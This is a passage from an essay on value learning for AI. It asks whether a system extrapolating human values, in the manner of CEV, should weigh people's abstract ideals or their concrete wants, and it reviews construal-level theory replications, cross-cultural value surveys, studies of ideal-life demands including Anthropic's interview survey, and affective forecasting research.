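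With this method, the modelled Irene would foresee particular days in a commune instead of telling the AI whether she supports communes. She would foresee who cooks, where her son's inhalers come from, and what happens when somebody plays music at midnight and there is no landlord to ring. Her libertarian neighbour would foresee the same days, and their reactions might be much closer than their opinions about money. The woman who has already lived in two communes would probably keep her ideal, because she knows what those days are like.

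Some ideals would survive this treatment and still divide people. A believer may think everyone ought to worship, even after foreseeing every consequence. When Armstrong asked whether this had always been the plan, Yudkowsky also said that he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly at the time and was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges. His reply brings CEV closer to learning from concrete wants, since the AI would learn mostly from how people react to specific situations.

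Other commenters doubted that everyday agreement is worth much. One said that social reality produces convergence easily, and another replied that it produces convergence of behaviour, which people can enforce quickly, but not necessarily of values, which change slowly. If Irene's neighbour turns his music down at ten because the other tenants would complain, an AI that learns from his behaviour may conclude that he likes quiet evenings. This apparent agreement would last only as long as he had to worry about complaints. The objection matters most if the AI is very powerful, because someone it helps may no longer need to care what the neighbours think.

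The thread also contains an argument for extrapolating first. One commenter said that people who want different things can compromise on a joint plan, and that history suggests they are getting better at cooperating, so further extrapolation should make agreement easier. Another answered that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends. A third parodied the hope that disagreement will disappear by claiming, as either a Marxist or a libertarian could, that everyone who rejects his ideology had a bad childhood or hasn't understood the mathematics, and will get over it once extrapolated.

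Two commenters looked for ways to do without universal agreement. One suggested giving each community its own CEV, but someone replied that this would make the division into communities permanent, and people might later regret it. The other proposed that the AI act for a group only on what its members' current and extrapolated wishes have in common. This is stricter than either order of operations. The three tenants at 4, 5 and 6 would get nothing if their extrapolated wishes diverged, but the AI also couldn't impose a conclusion that none of them yet accepts.

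### Where near mode and far mode come from

Armstrong borrowed his vocabulary from a wider discussion. In the Overcoming Bias post *Voting Is A Far Fest*, the economist Robin Hanson describes people as being in a near mode when they make concrete choices about their own lives, especially about what they consume in private. They move towards a far mode as a choice concerns a more distant future or a wider range of people. Hanson uses this to explain why voters might choose badly even if each knew their vote would decide the result.

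The psychology behind these terms is *construal-level theory*, which Trope and Liberman (2003) apply to time in *Temporal Construal*. They propose that people think of a distant event in terms of a few abstract features that seem essential, and a near event in terms of its concrete and incidental details. For example, someone may think of an act in the distant future as "helping another person", but think of the same act as giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night when it is about to happen. If the abstract description is more attractive than the concrete one, the act will seem more attractive when it is further in the future.

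Trope and Liberman explain this as an overgeneralised habit. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, so they get used to thinking abstractly about distant events, and continue to do so even when they have the same information about near and distant ones. Trope and Liberman also expect people to be overconfident about the distant future, because they ignore the details that would make them doubt their predictions. If this is right, Irene might feel surer about life in a commune in 2050 than about life in a new flat next month.

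Other researchers connected distance to ideals. Kivetz and Tyler (2007), in *Tomorrow I'll be me*, distinguished an idealistic self from a pragmatic one and linked a person's time perspective to which self becomes active. Freitas, Langsam and colleagues (2008) asked whether people favour politicians whose personal qualities they would like to have themselves. Those qualities predicted evaluations and votes better among participants focusing on the distant future than among those focusing on the near future. Ledgerwood, Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Flexibility and Consistency in Evaluative Responding*, discussed ideology and political behaviour as indirect evidence for the theory.

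Together, these studies suggest that Irene is idealistic and wants communes when she thinks about the distant future, but is pragmatic and wants a flat when she thinks about the near future. This explanation assumes that distance changes how people think, and larger studies have found much less evidence that it does.

### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's basic prediction on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. One of its four experiments repeated a 1998 study by Liberman and Trope, which had 32 participants. Each person imagined doing 19 activities, either tomorrow or next year, and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For example, locking a door could be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house".

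The table gives the effects as d, the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A positive d means people chose more abstract descriptions for the more distant case, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Distant case and near case | Effect in the original study | Effect in the new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Next year, tomorrow | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A faraway city, the home city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
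| Social | An unlike person, a similar person | No direct original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A 5 percent chance, a 95 percent chance | No direct original | 0.03 |

For distance in time, the average number of abstract choices rose from 9.09 to 9.41 out of 19. A researcher would need almost 5,000 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this small, while the typical earlier experiment had 70. The reversed result for social distance probably came from the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions tended to sound nicer, and people described someone like themselves more favourably. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the effect disappeared.

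Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had predicted a similar result before the data came in, saying the project would find effects below 0.2. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference on improving psychological research, reported a separate test that covered more of the literature. It repeated 20 randomly selected studies with 2.5 times as many participants. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10, so the effects explained about 1 percent of the variation or less.

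Defenders of the theory think the multilab project was badly run. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on it, lists inattentive participants, people who answered in a language that wasn't their own, translations that changed the meaning, and weak or confusing ways of creating distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new replication, both of which found an effect of time. Some of these criticisms matter less than they first appear. About 17 percent of participants failed a comprehension check, but the effect of time was still 0.08 when they were excluded, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effects varied with language or country. The commentary may well be right that time has some effect on how abstractly people think, but much more evidence would be needed to support an effect of 0.92, and inattentive participants in one project don't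 explain the results of the audit.

These failures remove most of the support for the neat account of Irene. An AI shouldn't assume that an idealistic self takes over whenever she thinks about something far away, or discount what she says about 2050 just because it is far off. The multilab project didn't test whether distance changes people's choices, so it doesn't directly contradict Kivetz and Tyler or Freitas and colleagues. But their explanation depends on distance making people think more abstractly, and Calderon and colleagues ask how such a tiny effect could produce the large changes in behaviour that earlier studies reported.

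Yudkowsky's reply to Armstrong is weakened less, because it depends only on people responding differently to slogans than to detailed scenarios, whatever the distance. When researchers directly asked people to imagine events in either concrete or abstract terms, the two instructions led to choices that differed by 1.42 standard deviations on the same questionnaire. So people can think concretely when asked to, though this doesn't show that they would then want different things.

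### A change within a person and a difference between people

Armstrong's claim is also separate from construal-level theory, although he uses its vocabulary. The theory predicts how one person's thinking changes with distance, while Armstrong claims that people disagree more about distant questions than near ones, and either could be true without the other.

Suppose a person's overall rating of communal life is

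V = w · A + (1 − w) · C

where A is her rating of the abstract idea, C is her rating of the daily reality, and w is the weight she gives to the idea. According to the theory, w rises with distance. Let it be 0.2 for a commune she could join tomorrow and 0.8 for one in thirty years.

Irene rates the idea at 9 and her libertarian neighbour rates it at 1, but both rate the daily reality at 3. Their overall ratings for tomorrow are 4.2 and 2.6, a gap of 1.6. For thirty years ahead, they are 7.8 and 1.4, a gap of 6.4. The greater distance in time widens their disagreement, as Armstrong would expect.

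Suppose Irene has a friend who also rates the idea at 9 but loves cooking for forty people, and so rates the daily reality at 9 too. Their overall ratings differ by 4.8 for tomorrow but by only 1.2 for thirty years ahead. So even if construal-level theory were entirely correct, it wouldn't settle whether grand ideals divide people. That depends on how much people disagree about the ideas compared with the details.

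If the theory is wrong and w never changes, Armstrong may still be right, because "How should the world be?" and "What do you need this week?" are different questions. People can disagree more about one than the other even if they think about both in the same mode. We therefore need direct evidence about how much people agree.

### How much people agree

The best evidence for Armstrong's first step comes from Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*. They sent prompts to the phones of 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days, asking whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral in the past hour. About 29 percent of the 13,240 reports described such an event.

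Religious and nonreligious people reported doing good and bad things about equally often. A separate group of 249 judges read descriptions of the acts and rated the two groups' good deeds as equally right and their bad deeds as equally wrong. Liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty more often, while conservatives mentioned loyalty, authority and sanctity more often, but Hofmann and colleagues call these differences "more a matter of nuance". About half of all the events concerned caring for people or harming them. Live Science's *Religion Doesn't Make People More Moral, Study Finds* likewise reports that liberals and conservatives tended to behave about equally morally.

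This fits what Armstrong says about everyday conduct, though the study relied on self-reports and covered only two neighbouring countries. It also gives some support to the commenter who distinguished behaviour from values. Religious participants behaved much like the others, but felt more guilt and embarrassment about their bad deeds and more pride and gratitude about their good ones.

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that people broadly agree about general values. We would expect sharp disagreement if Armstrong's argument applied to everything abstract. They used surveys from 63 nations in which people rated values as guiding principles in their own lives. The surveys covered roughly representative samples from 13 nations, as well as samples of teachers and of students, each from more than 50 nations. Benevolence, which includes honesty and helpfulness,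 ranked first on average in all three sets of samples. Self-direction and universalism, which includes equality and social justice, came next, and power came last. In the representative samples, a nation's ratings had an average correlation of 0.92 with those of the other nations.

The main exceptions were the black African samples, which put conformity first and rated self-direction unusually low. The average correlation for African student samples was 0.73. Schwartz and Bardi note that rating abstract values on a numerical scale doesn't suit everyone and that a few samples gave less reliable answers. But the African samples resembled one another closely enough to suggest a real difference.

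These correlations compare national averages, which can hide disagreement within a country. Two countries would have identical averages if half the people in each rated equality at 7 and tradition at 3, and the other half did the reverse. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at individuals as well as countries, using three datasets of more than 40,000 people each. They still found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and people largely agreed on the importance of values related to autonomy, relationships and competence.

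Agreement on general values may also come partly from social pressure. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies teach values that help groups survive and discourage those that cause trouble. But they think people internalise these values, so others no longer have to enforce them constantly. A child who shares her toys because her father is watching may grow up to like sharing. If so, the commenters' distinction between enforced and shared values depends partly on how long the values have been enforced.

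Nobody in these studies described an ideal world, so the studies don't test Armstrong's third step directly. They do suggest that people disagree more about some abstract things than others. Irene and her neighbour could both rank honesty, freedom and kindness near the top and behave equally well on the stairs. They disagree about how society should be arranged, such as whether people should own buildings or use money. An AI that looked only for shared values could therefore find that they agree without learning whether it should abolish rent.

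Whether extrapolation would bring Irene and her neighbour together depends on why they disagree about arrangements. Irene may believe that money makes people unkind, while her neighbour believes that communes make them servile. Better evidence could then bring them closer, so in that case the AI should extrapolate first. But they may also agree on all the facts and differ over how much freedom to give up for equality. More knowledge wouldn't settle that, and if each wished to hold their principles more consistently, extrapolation would push them further apart.

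## How much people ask for when limits are removed

Asking whether an AI should follow people's ideals or their wants assumes that many people, like Irene, have grand ideals and modest wants. Psychologists have tested part of this assumption by asking people what they would choose if they had no limits.

### Ideal levels of good things

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,392 people in nine regions about their ideal life and asked them to think carefully before answering. Participants chose their ideal happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. The top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", and the top of the freedom scale meant absolute freedom. They could also write in any IQ and any lifespan, including "forever".

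The answers clustered between 70 and 80, though nearly everyone should have chosen 100 if people want as much of every good thing as they can get. More than a third of participants wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted complete happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 years with a magic pill for eternal youth. Even with the pill, only 29 percent wanted to live forever.

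A second study in 27 countries produced similar results. Its abstract gives the sample as 6,239 people, though the analysis used the 5,650 who remained after screening and an attention check.

Hornsey and colleagues had predicted more moderate ideals in *holistic* cultures, their term for cultures shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions tend to treat good and bad experiences as connected and always changing, so a life of unbroken happiness may not seem ideal, or even possible.

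| Ideal for oneself | First study, holistic cultures | First study, other cultures | Second study, holistic cultures | Second study, other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five 0–100 scales | 74 | 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Average IQ | 118 | 127 | 125 | 128 |
| Median lifespan, normal ageing | 85 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Median lifespan, eternal youth | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

People in some Asian countries tend to avoid the ends of rating scales, which could explain the first row but not the lifespans, since participants wrote those in themselves. People in Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but not holistic in this sense, had some of the highest ideals. However, Hornsey and colleagues never measured holistic thinking directly, and the difference in IQ was very small in the second study.

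The questions also covered ideals for the participant's own country, including its morality, equality of opportunity, crime and technology. Holistic and other cultures did not differ reliably on the combined scale. In the first study, holistic cultures averaged 71 and other cultures averaged 73.

The average ideal for society was lower than the average ideal for oneself in eight of the nine regions and in 25 of the 27 countries. In Mexico, for example, people averaged 84 for themselves and 72 for society. This counts against the idea that people become more demanding when they think about society, but the comparison is loose because the two lists contain different things. A person can want complete health without wanting her country to have "absolute ambition in all things".

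These scales also measure how much of a quality people want, not how much of the world they want to change. Irene and her neighbour could both put equality of opportunity at 75, even if Irene wants to abolish money and her neighbour wants to keep landlords. So moderate answers about society don't show that people would be content with small changes to it.

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) also found that few people want the maximum. Of about 13,000 people in 49 countries, roughly 15 percent chose the highest possible level of happiness as their ideal. About a quarter did not want to be happier than they were, although they could have been. Ideals were higher in countries where people were already happier, so some modest ideals may reflect low expectations.

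But the two research teams found high ideals in different countries. Germany had the fifth-lowest average of the 27 countries in Hornsey and colleagues' second study, and Mexico had the highest. In Krys and colleagues' data, 86 percent of Germans thought the ideal was to be at least "very happy", and Latin American countries had lower ideals than north-western Europe. One reason may be that Krys and colleagues asked only about satisfaction with life, and asked how "the ideal or perfect person" would answer. An AI that used either study to guess what a German user wants could easily guess wrong.

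### The price of an ideal life

Money might seem a better test, since people can use it for almost anything. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose the lottery prize that would give it to them. The prizes rose in multiples of ten from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Every lottery had the same odds, and a bigger prize required no extra work or crime.

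Bain (2022) reports in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that in 86 percent of the countries studied, most people chose a prize of $10 million or less to achieve their ideal life. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose the top prize ranged from 8 to 39 percent across countries.

Ten million dollars is modest only compared with a hundred billion. Spread over fifty years, it is $200,000 a year, enough for Irene to buy the quiet flat and probably a second one. Still, most people named a sum that would be enough. Their wants look *satiable*, meaning that limited resources could fully or almost fully meet them. This will matter when an AI has to divide resources among many people.

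People who chose $100 billion tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that accept inequality and emphasise group life. Almost 40 percent of Indonesians chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20 percent of people in the UK. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) mentions China as an exception, since it has that kind of culture but few people there wanted unlimited wealth. A country's level of economic development made no difference.

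Someone might choose the top prize for unselfish reasons. With $100 billion, Irene could buy thousands of buildings and give them to their tenants. People who chose that prize were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, but they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values. Perhaps they were making a selfish choice sound better, or perhaps they couldn't think what else to do with so much money. Most participants turned down a fortune that could have paid for a grand plan, possibly because the question told them to think about their own lives.

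Many economists assume that people always want more. Bain writes in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that some of them responded by citing Richard Easterlin's work on American surveys from 1975 to 1991. Easterlin concluded that as people's incomes rose, they still wanted about two more items than they had from a list of ten, which included a second car and a vacation home.

In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno went back to the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that those with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants, and that many people had none. Ten items can't cover everything a person might want, but only about half the participants said they wanted a lot of money. This is good evidence that insatiable wants aren't universal. It doesn't show whether someone who chose $1 million would still think it was enough after having it for ten years.

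### A magic wand and a list of hopes

Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask 80,508 Claude users what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. People answered in their own words, and Claude then put each person's answer into a single category.

| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation, such as better health or self-understanding | 13.7% |
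| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

Fewer than one person in ten mainly wanted to change society. Most wanted something for their own work or life, and 81 percent said AI had already taken a step towards it. Some of those steps may have been small ones towards a large goal, but many people were clearly asking for little more than they already had.

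When the interviewer asked follow-up questions, people often went from talking about work to talking about home, as those who wanted help with e-mail did. An office worker in Colombia valued being more efficient because it had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less effort on clients and more time reading. These deeper wants are no grander than the first answers. If an AI asks Irene why she wants something, it may find a more important want that is just as modest.

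The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* concluded that people wanted time most. But the largest single category was professional excellence, and time freedom came fourth. The conclusion is better supported if we combine time freedom with life management and financial independence, which together make up about a third of the answers. Anthropic describes this group as wanting to make room for life.

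A second survey seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a YouGov poll of 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI. Each chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first, with 48 percent, and helping people with disabilities came second, with 36 percent. Making life easier in general got 23 percent. Random choices would have given each hope about 18 percent.

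The list made it easy to choose a large hope that might not have come to mind in an interview. It also let people choose a cure for Alzheimer's alongside two other hopes, while the interview study recorded only one main wish per person. Curing a disease can also be a personal wish, as it was for the Polish engineer with a sick daughter.

### How the question shapes the answer

The interviewer's wording probably contributed to the difference too. One participant published a transcript as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The interviewer first asked what the participant had last used a chatbot for, and then what they would choose if AI could help "with anything in your life". The participant, who builds software, asked for help with research and planning for side projects. When the interviewer later asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their values, the participant objected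 to autonomous systems replacing large parts of the economy.

So this participant already had views about society and gave them when a question called for them. When interviewees were asked which developments they would not want, 22 percent mentioned jobs and the economy and 15 percent mentioned governance. These figures count every concern a person raised, so we can't compare them directly with the 9.4 percent. But they suggest that someone who would use a magic wand to get a tidier inbox may also have larger ideals.

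Around 1960, interviewers for a study by Hadley Cantril asked 18,653 adults in 14 countries about their hopes for themselves and for their country. The World Database of Happiness lists the headings used for the answers. Those for personal hopes include owning a house, having a good job and being a decent person, and those for national hopes include honest government, social justice and an end to discrimination. The headings don't show how common each hope was, but they fit the idea that the same people can want a house for themselves and justice for everyone.

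Smaller changes in wording also matter. Researchers often measure well-being with the Cantril Ladder, which asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life at the top. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* compares this with a version that leaves out the ladder. With the ladder, people used more words such as "rich" and "successful", a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Without it, they thought of money more as security than as wealth, and said more about health and family. An AI that asked Irene how to get her "to the top" might therefore learn less about her son than one that asked what a good life would be.

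An unstated assumption about health can greatly change how long people say they want to live. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, compared answers with and without a promise of good health. *Bridging expectations and science* reports that 65 percent of people preferred to live to 85 without the promise, but when promised continued physical and mental health, 80 percent wanted to live past 120 and 53 percent wanted to live indefinitely.

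The people who chose 85 may have been picturing illness, even though nobody had mentioned it. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* describes a 2018 survey in Japan in which the average desired lifespan was 77, several years below life expectancy. People who wanted shorter lives tended to worry about illness, poverty or isolation in old age. If Irene told an AI that she wanted to live to 80, she might think 80 years are enough, or she might be afraid of ending up in a care home. If it is the care home, the AI should help her with that problem before it concludes that she doesn't want to live longer.

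But the wording of the question doesn't fully explain how much people ask for. When Hornsey and colleagues promised participants eternal youth, the median lifespan chosen was still only 120 years. Their participants also didn't give more extreme answers about society than about themselves. Asking about society leads people to talk about more of the world, but it doesn't always make them ask for more.

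### Imagined choices and sorted answers

Nobody in these studies received the life or the money they chose. A person may turn down $100 billion in a survey because wanting it sounds greedy, then accept it as an inheritance. Someone who ticks "curing diseases" gives up nothing for it, so an AI can't learn from that answer how much of their own comfort they would trade for medical research.

People may also ask for little because they can't picture more. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that participants may have found a perfect society harder to imagine than a perfect life, which would make their answers about society less reliable. Even the answers about the self could be unstable. Offered eternal youth, Peruvians chose a median lifespan of 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second. The question about intelligence came with a diagram that marked 100 as average and 160 as exceptionally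 gifted. An ideal of 123 may reflect that diagram as much as what people would do with a better mind.

The interview study has a narrower sample than the others. Its participants were active Claude users who already found AI useful, and many used it for work, which probably helps explain why professional excellence came first. The American survey avoids that problem because it weighted its sample to match the population, but it covers only one country.

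Using Claude to sort the interviews adds another source of error. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, tested this kind of sorting on 1,500 written answers about how AI should behave. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On a sample of the answers, kappa was 0.55 between a language model and a person, and 0.49 between two people. The model agreed with a person about as well as a second person did, but neither agreement was strong.

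Classification errors affect small categories most. If Claude had wrongly moved 3 percent of the personal answers into societal transformation, those errors would account for almost 3 of that category's 9.4 percentage points. Errors in the other direction could undercount people with grand ideals. Some answers also fit two categories, and allowing only one per person discards part of what they said. An AI learning from Irene doesn't need that rule, and can record that she wants a quiet flat for herself and communes for everyone.

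## How well people predict what will satisfy them

Irene wants a quiet flat and expects to feel better once she has moved. She also wants communes and expects people to live better once they stop using money. An AI that averages her wants and her ideals has to determine which is the noisier measure of her values, and that depends partly on how often such predictions come true.

Psychologists use the term *affective forecasting* for predicting how one will feel about a future event or circumstance. Irene may be right that the flat will please her but wrong about how strongly or for how long. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review for donors, researchers and policymakers, reports that people very accurately predict a feeling's *valence* (whether it will be good or bad) but often misjudge its strength and duration.

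The usual mistake is to overestimate how strongly or how long a future event will affect one's feelings, which is called the *impact bias*. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that people overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a relationship ended, women overestimated how unhappy an unwelcome pregnancy test result would make them, and professors overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after a university refused them tenure, a permanent post.

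### Breakups and tenure

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), one of the founding studies, asked 532 students at the University of Texas how happy they were in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. The study compared these forecasts with the answers of students who had recently had the experience. It then made the same comparison for assistant professors and tenure decisions.

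| Event | Predicted happiness | Happiness of people who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| A breakup in the past two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| A relationship of up to six months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Refusal of tenure in the past five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Award of tenure in the past five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |

Students who had never had a breakup rated their present happiness at 5.27 and expected a breakup to lower it by more than a point. Students who had recently had one were about as happy as those who never had. Single students' predictions about relationships were accurate.

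This design compares different people, and some of the students may have ended the relationship themselves and been glad to. The second study avoids that problem because hardly anyone wants to be refused tenure, but only seven of its professors had been refused in the past five years.

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of such errors. People may picture the wrong event, hold false theories about what makes them happy, or exaggerate a forecast to motivate or comfort themselves. They may also start from their first reaction and adjust too little for the passage of time. The other two causes have received the most attention.

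One is *focalism*, which means thinking about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. When Irene imagines the new flat, she thinks of the silence and forgets that she will still spend a lot of time there looking for her son's other shoe and worrying about work.

The other cause is *immune neglect*. People are good at making the best of bad news, often by finding reasons why they never really wanted the thing they lost, but they don't foresee doing this. If another tenant gets the flat, Irene may decide within a month that it was damp and too far out. Immune neglect applies only to bad events, which would explain why the students were wrong about breakups but right about relationships. It can still affect an ideal, because someone who longs for a different world usually also predicts how miserable people will be without it.

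### California and the focusing illusion

Focalism is closely related to the *focusing illusion*, in which people give a factor too much weight in a judgment because they are attending to it. The best-known demonstration is *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998), which surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5, while others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

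After adjusting for differences such as ethnicity, the researchers found that Californians and Midwesterners were equally satisfied with their lives, to within 0.01 points. But Midwesterners predicted that a student like them would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians predicted a gap of 0.64.

The students were right that Californians were much more satisfied with their winters, by about 4 points, but they overestimated how much the weather mattered. They rated climate as more important when thinking about someone in the other region than when thinking about someone in their own. When Schkade and Kahneman controlled for predicted satisfaction with winter weather, the predicted advantage of California disappeared.

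We can put the mechanism into a simple formula:

Satisfaction = Σᵢ wᵢ · sᵢ

Here sᵢ is how satisfied someone is with one part of life, such as noise, money or friends, and wᵢ is how much that part counts toward their overall satisfaction. Suppose noise has a weight of 0.1 in Irene's ordinary life, but she gives it 0.5 while flat-hunting. If the new flat raises her satisfaction with noise by 4 points, she will predict an overall gain of 2 points but get only 0.4.

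Students in the study imagined someone else's life rather than predicting what would happen if they themselves moved, and the study did not follow anyone who did move. People in the two regions may also use the scale differently. But there is some evidence that the illusion fades as people get to know someone in the situation they are imagining. In the same paper, Schkade and Kahneman describe a smaller survey of 119 students. Those who had never known a paraplegic thought that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43 percent of the time and a good mood 32 percent. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative put the figures at 20 and 53 percent.

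Attention may also affect how people judge the lives they already have. Schkade and Kahneman cite an experiment by Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, who asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the two answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. The number of dates therefore accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in reported happiness in the first case and 44 percent in the second.

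Not every question has such a large effect. Schkade and Kahneman told half of their participants that the survey was about climate and well-being, and this didn't change how important they rated climate. If an AI asks Irene about her landlord and then about her life, the first question might affect her second answer a lot or hardly at all, so the AI should vary the order and check whether her answers change.

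Forecasts about housing can go wrong in the same way. Happier Lives Institute describes a 2003 study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert of students about to be randomly assigned to university dormitories. The buildings differed a lot physically and much less socially. The students' forecasts depended more on the physical features, although they said when asked directly that social life mattered more. Irene could easily make the same mistake with a list of flats, because photographs and floor plans let her compare the kitchens but not the neighbours, who may matter more.

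### A dispute about the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the usual method makes people look worse at predicting their feelings than they are. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". After the event, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think about the event, so the two answers measure different things.

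Researchers surveyed 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Students who preferred John McCain predicted they would be very unhappy if Barack Obama won. When later asked how happy they were in general, these students turned out to have overestimated their unhappiness by 1.44 standard deviations. When asked how happy they were about Obama's victory, the error was only 0.05 standard deviations. The correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.30 for the general question and 0.89 for the specific one.

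The 0.89 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it covers both candidates' supporters, and it is easy to predict that Obama's supporters will be happier than McCain's about Obama's victory. In a similar study of exam grades, the correlation for the specific question was only 0.31.

Other results support their explanation more directly. When Levine and colleagues asked 99 students the general question about a future election, roughly three-quarters said they took it to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind. In the exam study, the researchers put two extra questions before the general one to make its meaning clear. Among students who got a worse grade than they expected, this reduced the average error from 1.94 to 0.63 points on a nine-point scale.

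In a combined analysis of 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants, people overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked a general question after a delay. The overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations for specific questions asked after a delay, and close to zero for specific questions asked immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out contrary studies, misclassified others, and mixed in experiments designed to reduce the bias. Their corrections raised the figure from 0.37 to 0.53 for delayed specific questions and from about zero to 0.50 for immediate ones.

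In a rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) disputed the recoding and said the general question after a delay still produced the largest errors. They also reported a new experiment on what counts as a delay. People who had read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who had just read the article rated their feelings at 4.33, which wasn't reliably different. Those who watched a neutral two-minute video before giving their rating averaged 2.93. So a strong feeling can fade, or at least drop out of mind, within about two minutes.

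The two sides disagree about how well people predict their feelings about an event, and Wilson and Gilbert's figures suggest that these predictions are far from perfect. But both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* later found that this overestimate grows as time passes after the event. It also found that people misjudged how often they would feel an emotion, and attributed these errors to changes in how often they thought about the event.

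An AI therefore has to decide which forecast it needs. If it asks Irene how pleased she will be with the quiet flat, her answer may be a fair guide to how she will feel when she notices the quiet, but it is a poor guide to how much happier she will be on an average day. Neither is obviously the right target. She may care about having a home she is glad of whenever she thinks about it, even if she rarely does.

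Overestimating also does less harm when Irene is comparing options. If she expects every flat to make her twice as happy as it will, she will still rank them correctly. The California and dormitory studies are more worrying because they found that people gave the wrong weight to the differences between options, which can change the ranking.

### Forecasts about ordinary days and an election

Most of this research concerns unusual events. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, tested routine forecasts. For a week, 209 people in Australia predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, then answered up to nine phone prompts about how they felt at that moment.

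On a scale from 0 to 100, people overestimated the next day's positive feelings by about 3 points and its negative feelings by about 6. When they predicted the whole week in advance, they overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points. Part of the error depends on how actual feelings are measured. When the researchers used people's own summary of the day instead of their answers to the prompts, the overestimate of negative feelings for the next day disappeared.

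In a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to each morning and predicted how it would make them feel. In the evening, they rated how it had made them feel. On a five-point scale, they expected it to make them feel 0.16 points worse than it did. Moeck and colleagues conclude that people predict their feelings reasonably accurately in everyday life.

That is fair for average levels, but it somewhat overstates how well people tell good days from bad ones. When people predicted that the next day would be 10 points better than usual for them, it was about 3 points better. Noisy ratings probably explain some of the gap, but Irene's forecasts of her next day may still be only a rough guide.

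Elections are closer to what she has in mind when she talks about communes, since they change how a whole country is run. *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Stavrova, 2026) followed 623 Americans from three weeks before the vote to sixteen weeks after it. After Donald Trump won, Democratic supporters became less satisfied, less optimistic and more cynical, felt less control over their lives, and trusted institutions less. Republican supporters moved in the opposite direction. Some of the changes lasted up to four months.

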